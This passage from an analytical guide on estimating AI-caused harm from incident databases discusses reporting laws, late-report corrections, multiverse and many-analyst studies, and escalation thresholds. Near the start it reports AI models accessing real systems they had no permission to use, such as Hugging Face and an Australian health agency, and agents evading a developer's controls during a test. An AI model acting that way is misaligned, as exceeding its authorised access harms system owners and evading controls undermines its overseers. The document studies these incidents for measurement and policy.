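Severity ratings for these cases would depend on what the rater considers. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that the Medicare breach appeared to be "a significant escalation in seriousness". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the Hugging Face attack as the most severe the company has found. A government health agency is arguably a more sensitive target, but the models got much deeper into Hugging Face's systems.

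The harm recorded for an incident can also change when the data are revised. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September to say it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, OpenAI's statement at the end of the month, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. A severity rating based on the email would have been too low.

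Whether all these cases count as loss of control depends on the definition. Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It had asked the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, so for most of the time they assumed that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise. It considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If loss of control means acting on systems the model had no permission to access, all three incidents count. If the model must also have continued after recognising that its target was real, only one incident counts, though that incident accounts for four of the six runs.

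OpenAI moved in the other direction, first treating the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and later concluding that misaligned behaviour had driven it. A database that relied on each company's own label would have added a misalignment incident weeks after the attack, even though no new incident had occurred.

### What the reporting laws require

OpenAI said in September that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Laws in Europe, California and New York do set one for certain serious incidents, but they cover different events and start the clock at different times:

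| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, including deaths, serious damage to health or property, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | No duty to publish |
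| California's SB 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | Yearly report from a state office |

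The European deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice, but the underlying duty to report serious incidents without undue delay is binding.

A complete Californian record for 2026 might contain none of the four cases in the first table. Nobody seems to have been killed or injured, so the rule on loss of control wouldn't apply. The rule on deception excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring it out, and it requires evidence of a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify, since the agents evaded OpenAI's controls in a test of a different ability. In Europe, developers must report serious cybersecurity breaches, but the duty applies to models on the European market, and the main model behind the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

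The deadlines also cover only part of the lag, because they start when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach. If New York's 72-hour deadline had applied and OpenAI had met it, a regulator would have known after 57 days instead of 83. Under the EU's five-day deadline it would have been 59 days, and under California's 15-day deadline 69. Only better monitoring would have shortened the first 54 days, and a deadline that starts at discovery doesn't require developers to monitor. It could even discourage monitoring, since developers only have to report the incidents they find.

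Each law can cause a break in a series of incidents. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, in the middle of the summer's disclosures, so some later reports may reflect legal risk more than worse behaviour. But these reports are confidential, and would change a public count only if developers also published the incidents or somebody leaked the reports.

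California's first summary will provide a new count in 2027. Because the summary is anonymised, analysts won't be able to tell which of its incidents were already in the AI Incident Database. They should therefore plot the count as a separate series instead of adding it to an existing one.

New York's law could change the reporting lag as well as the count. If the 72-hour deadline leads developers to publish sooner, an analyst who still corrects for the long delays of 2026 will overestimate the incidents of early 2027. Developers may also report the same event to all three authorities, and adding the three totals would count it three times unless the authorities share an identifier for each incident. Australia may add a fourth set of rules, since its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

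## Combining the choices and stating the result

Suppose a database has recorded 180 harms of some kind in the year after a technology arrived. The analyst can defend a baseline of 120 or 150. The database has received either 80% or 90% of the reports it will eventually get. The technology may have caused the whole excess or only half of it, with a recession causing the rest. The estimate is then

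**estimated harm = (recorded events ÷ completeness − baseline) × attributable share**

| Baseline | Completeness | Technology caused all of the excess | Technology caused half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80% | 105 | 52.5 |
| 120 | 90% | 80 | 40 |
| 150 | 80% | 75 | 37.5 |
| 150 | 90% | 50 | 25 |

The largest result is more than four times the smallest, although no single choice changes the estimate by more than a factor of two. The attributable share matters most here. Reducing it from all to half lowers the estimate by 39 on average, compared with 22.5 for using the higher baseline and 19 for using the higher completeness. An analyst with one more week should therefore spend it on attribution.

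The correction for late reports has to be made before the baseline is subtracted, because the baseline comes from past years whose reports are complete. Subtracting first gives (180 − 120) ÷ 0.8 = 75 instead of (180 ÷ 0.8) − 120 = 105.

The eight results aren't equally sound. If the analyst chose 150 because it already allows for the recession, halving the excess would remove the recession's effect twice. That rules out 37.5 and 25, and the remaining six results range from 40 to 105.

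Random variation widens the range further. If the 180 events are independent, the 95% interval is about 72 to 138 for the estimate of 105, and about 10 to 40 for the estimate of 25.

The average of the eight estimates is 58, but it depends on which options the analyst happened to list. Adding one quarter as a third option for the attributable share would lower the average to 45 without any new evidence. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that standard meta-analysis assumes independent estimates from separate datasets, so it can't be used to pool these eight, which all come from one dataset. Running an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices is called a multiverse analysis, and according to *IPMAN* (2026), scholars mostly favour using it to find out which choices matter. For this example, a fair summary would be "25 to 105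 additional harms, depending mainly on how much of the excess the technology caused".

### Choosing before seeing the answer

An analyst can report either 25 or 105, depending on whether they want a small or large number, and defend every step. Analysts usually guard against this by writing down the method before seeing the data. The plan should name the source and search terms, the case definition, the baseline, the lag correction and the attribution rule. It should also specify which version of the data to use, because otherwise the analyst can keep downloading new copies and stop when the count looks right.

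Analysts have usually seen public incident counts before they plan their analysis, so a plan for analyzing last year's data is weak evidence that they didn't choose their methods to suit the result. A plan for next year's data is better evidence, because they haven't seen those counts.

Analysts should still be free to correct the planned method if it turns out to be wrong. They can publish both figures and explain the change, as Knutson and colleagues did when they revised the estimate of Germany's excess deaths from 195,000 to 122,000.

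Somebody also has to decide which variants are reasonable. *Boba* (2020), which presents software for multiverse analysis, retests a disputed claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. Seven decisions produced 1,728 versions of the analysis. Most gave a small positive effect, and only 3 estimates fell outside the range expected if the name had no effect. The large effects came almost exclusively from models that fitted the data badly. A reader who saw only the highest and lowest estimates would have had no reason to give those models less weight.

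Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, divide these jobs among three AI agents. The first lists the possible choices in a published study, the second rejects the invalid ones before any estimate exists, and the third runs the rest. They applied this method to ten published papers, for tens of dollars each. Five of the ten papers described a result as robust when their own data didn't support that description. A human team could divide the work the same way.

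### Sixteen groups, one dataset

Writing down the method in advance stops an analyst from choosing a method for the result it gives, but another analyst might have written down a different method. Kowall, Ahrenfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, measured how much such differences affect the result. Sixteen groups, mostly one person each, used the same European survey to study whether marital status influences the incidence of heart disease and stroke. They compared people who had never married with married people living with their partner. A result above 1 means a higher risk for the never-married.

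| What varied | Range of results |
|---|---|
| All 16 groups | 0.72 to 1.31 |
| The ten groups that strictly followed people over time | 0.95 to 1.31 |
| The six groups that wholly or partly used a snapshot | 0.72 to 1.02 |
| One team's analysis, changing only the definitions of marital status and disease | 1.10 to 1.23 |
| One team's analysis, changing only the adjustment for other factors | 1.10 to 1.16 |

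The groups disagreed even about whether being unmarried goes with more disease or less. Much of the disagreement came from the basic study design. When one team held the definitions, adjustment and statistical method fixed, a snapshot gave an estimate of 0.76 and following people over time gave 1.10. The 16 groups used 14 different sets of adjustment variables, and eight gave no reason for theirs, but the choice of variables hardly affected the result.

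The two designs answer different questions, because a snapshot shows who has had a heart attack and is still alive to take part, while following people over time shows who goes on to have one. The organisers had used the word "incidence" to suggest the second design, but six groups did something else. Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò (2025), in *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates*, recall a similar criticism of the study that popularised this approach, in which 29 teams examined whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Its question was vague, and the teams apparently tried to answer quite different ones. Agreeing on the exact question is therefore probably more useful than arguing about the statistical model.

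Most projects can't afford to pay sixteen groups (Kowall and colleagues offered €3,000 for each analysis), but AI agents are cheap. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran almost 5,000 AI analyses of three datasets. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and openly encouraged others to search for a result that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected 57% of the analyses by agents encouraged to search for support, compared with 23% of those by agents given neutral instructions. The instructions still shifted the results among analyses that passed, so checking each analysis for errors doesn't catch an analyst who picks a valid method because it gives the desired result.

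Using several analysts helps only if they work separately. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 agents the same stock-market data and six questions. On the trend in trading volume, the middle half of the answers spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. Nearly all of the disagreement came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, the span was at most 0.25 points. Written peer review barely changed the disagreements, but they shrank sharply once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because the agents copied those reports. So agreement among analysts who have read one another's answers is weak evidence that the answer is right.

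### When a trend is safer than a level

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more robust than levels because stable biases cancel when two periods are compared, provided the measurement method stays fixed. If a database records the same share of harms in both years, say 20%, then twice as many records means twice as much harm, even if that share is unknown. Levitt, Zonta and Ioannidis (2023), in *Excess death estimates from multiverse analysis in 2009–2021*, likewise found that country rankings by excess deaths were more stable than the estimates of excess deaths themselves.

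In the worked example, cancellation is only partial. Suppose the database records 216 events in the second year, 20% more than in the first, and the baseline and completeness are the same in both years:

| Baseline | Completeness | First-year excess | Second-year excess | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80% | 105 | 150 | 43% |
| 120 | 90% | 80 | 120 | 50% |
| 150 | 80% | 75 | 120 | 60% |
| 150 | 90% | 50 | 90 | 80% |

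The attributable share does not affect the growth rate, since halving both years' estimates leaves the growth unchanged. The other two choices still matter because the baseline is subtracted. The growth rate is much less uncertain than the level of harm, but the same error in both years can still nearly double it.

Cancellation fails in other situations too:

- **The recording probability changes.** Mengesha and colleagues used Verizon's yearly reports on data breaches, whose contributors vary from year to year. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while those in the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers put the fall down to noise and the change in contributors, and declined to classify the trend.
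- **The error is a fixed number instead of a fixed percentage.** If 20 false reports arrive every year and real incidents rise from 10 to 20, the record rises from 30 to 40. Harm has doubled, but the record has grown by a third.
- **The mix of harms changes.** Suppose a database records half of severe harms and 5% of minor ones. If severe harms stay at 100 and minor ones rise from 1,000 to 2,000, records grow by 50% and harms by 91%, even though neither recording probability has changed.
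- **The later period is less complete.** Mengesha and colleagues' software leaves a buffer of three months before it compares periods. On the reporting curve for driverless cars, about a quarter of incidents would still be missing three months after they happened.

Using a series that depends less on how hard people look for harm can help. *Estimating the course of the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany* found that trends estimated from deaths tended to be more robust to changes in testing policy than those estimated from confirmed cases.

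Estimating a trend also involves choices. The effective reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. It measures whether an epidemic is growing, and a constant rate of under-reporting has little effect on it. In *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023) compared eight ways of estimating this number from German COVID-19 data. According to *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, the results could differ substantially, mostly because the methods assumed different times between one infection and the next and smoothed the data over different numbers of days.

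### When to give no estimate

All eight results in the worked example are positive, so the analyst can at least say that the technology probably did harm. If a baseline of 210 were also defensible, some results would be negative, and the analyst would have to report that the direction of the effect is unknown.

Mengesha and colleagues applied their hundredfold limit on the plausible range to wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition in the United States. A handful of cases are documented each year, but seven federal agencies alone had run about 60,000 searches, and nobody has a full count of searches by state and local police. With so little evidence to narrow the range, they declined to estimate the number of arrests.

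Their software also gives no trend when either period has fewer than three matching incidents. It should therefore have given none for chatbots and self-harm, because the AI Incident Database had only two matches for 2024. The researchers still describe the database counts as consistent with the rise in their main estimate. Three is also a low minimum, because if the first year has three incidents, the second needs 12 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation for the difference.

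An analyst who declines to estimate a total can still publish the number of confirmed cases as a minimum and say which missing figure would make an estimate possible.

### Thresholds for acting

Regulators often have to respond before a good estimate exists, and which incidents they hear about depends on thresholds. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten incidents.

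The criteria form a sequence. The first two establish whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. The third requires immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and loss of the developer's control. The fourth groups incidents with a common cause. The others cover severity, spread across borders, irreversible harm and near misses.

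| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | Escalate | Severe only when counted together |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Severe only when counted together |
| Russian influence campaigns | Escalate | Common cause, spread across borders |
| Russian-linked sites that fed disinformation into AI training data | Escalate | Common cause, spread across borders |
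| Exposed database of a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss with little actual harm |
| Agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Below the threshold, but a sign of wider risk |
| Alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI involvement unconfirmed |
| Military targeting systems | Discard | Out of scope |
| Alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

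Criteria applied to each incident separately would have missed the Grok images and the psychological harm. Even with grouping, neither reached the required severity of 4 out of 5 in any one category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no way to add those scores together. The researchers still report that both passed the severity test once grouped. This is hard to reconcile with the scores and suggests that the result was decided by judgement.

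They find the same gaps in existing laws. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, harm the developer may never see. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. The EU's rules for digital failures at financial firms use lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, and require firms to add up incidents with the same root cause.

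The test shows where such criteria can fail, but not how often. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. They included no batch of routine incidents, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The psychological case also has an attribution problem, because it relies on OpenAI's figure of about 500,000 weekly users who show signs of a mental health crisis, and many of them would show those signs without a chatbot.

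Harms like this have no start date, so an alarm triggered by their existence would always be on. Gomez and colleagues propose responding to an abnormal change in the rate instead, as banks do with fraud losses. They acknowledge that this needs a reliable baseline, and that there are too few recorded AI incidents to build one. The threshold also has to be compared with a count corrected for incomplete data. With a threshold of 210, the 180 recorded events in the worked example would trigger an alarm if the data are 80% complete (a corrected count of 225) but not if they are 90% complete (200).

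### A false alarm or a late one

Waiting for complete data reduces false alarms, but harm continues in the meantime. If acting on a false alarm costs C, and waiting when the harm is real costs L, acting now is cheaper on average when

**probability that the harm is real > C ÷ (C + L)**

If an unnecessary restriction would cost $1 million and a month's delay would allow $9 million of harm, a 10% probability is enough.

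Gomez and colleagues would act before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The formula can justify acting when harm is less likely. If L is 99 times C, a 1% probability is enough. But 99 of 100 such alarms would be false, and people might start to ignore them. It makes sense to begin with small steps that are easy to undo, such as asking a developer for its logs, and to require stronger evidence for a ban.

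A decision often doesn't require a precise estimate. Suppose a restriction would prevent all the harm in the worked example. It is worthwhile under all eight results if it costs as much as 20 harms, and under none if it costs as much as 120. If it costs as much as 60, it is worthwhile under three results, all of which assume that the technology caused the whole excess. A regulator in that position should investigate how much of the excess the technology caused instead of waiting for the last late reports.

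### Writing a forecast question about harm

Even a question as specific as "Will AI incidents rise by more than 60% in 2024?" had two answers, because the AI Index revised its 2023 count and the rise changed from 89% to 56%. The choice of source matters just as much. The two main databases had 12 and 77 matches for chatbots and self-harm.

Besides a case definition, a forecast question needs a source, a vintage and an attribution rule. For example:

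*How many incidents with an event date in 2027 will the AI Incident Database list on 1 July 2028 in which, under a published rule, two named reviewers agree that an AI agent overrode its operator's instructions?*

The question should also specify what happens if the reviewers disagree or the database changes its method. Even then, forecasters are predicting the number of records, which depends on what journalists and editors do as well as what agents do.

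### Questions to ask about a published estimate

1. What do the authors compare the harm with, and would that comparison have held without the technology?
2. Which years does the baseline use, and does it allow for a trend and for changes in the population?
3. Do the periods differ in season, length or number of working days?
4. Does the chart use the date of the harm or the date of the report?
5. When did the authors copy the data, and what share of the reports had arrived by then?
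6. Is there a written case definition, and did it or the search change during the period?
7. What is the unit: an incident, a victim, an agent or a news article? Did anyone remove duplicates?
8. Who decided that the technology was the cause, and how many cases would have occurred by coincidence?
9. Did use grow? Would a different measure of exposure reverse the result?
10. Did press coverage, reporting rules or the effort spent searching change?
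11. How many events is the estimate based on, and could chance explain the difference?
12. Does the interval include the choice of method, or only chance?
13. Did the authors fix their method before seeing the result, and did they publish the other reasonable versions?
14. Which single choice would change the answer most, and what evidence supports the one they made?
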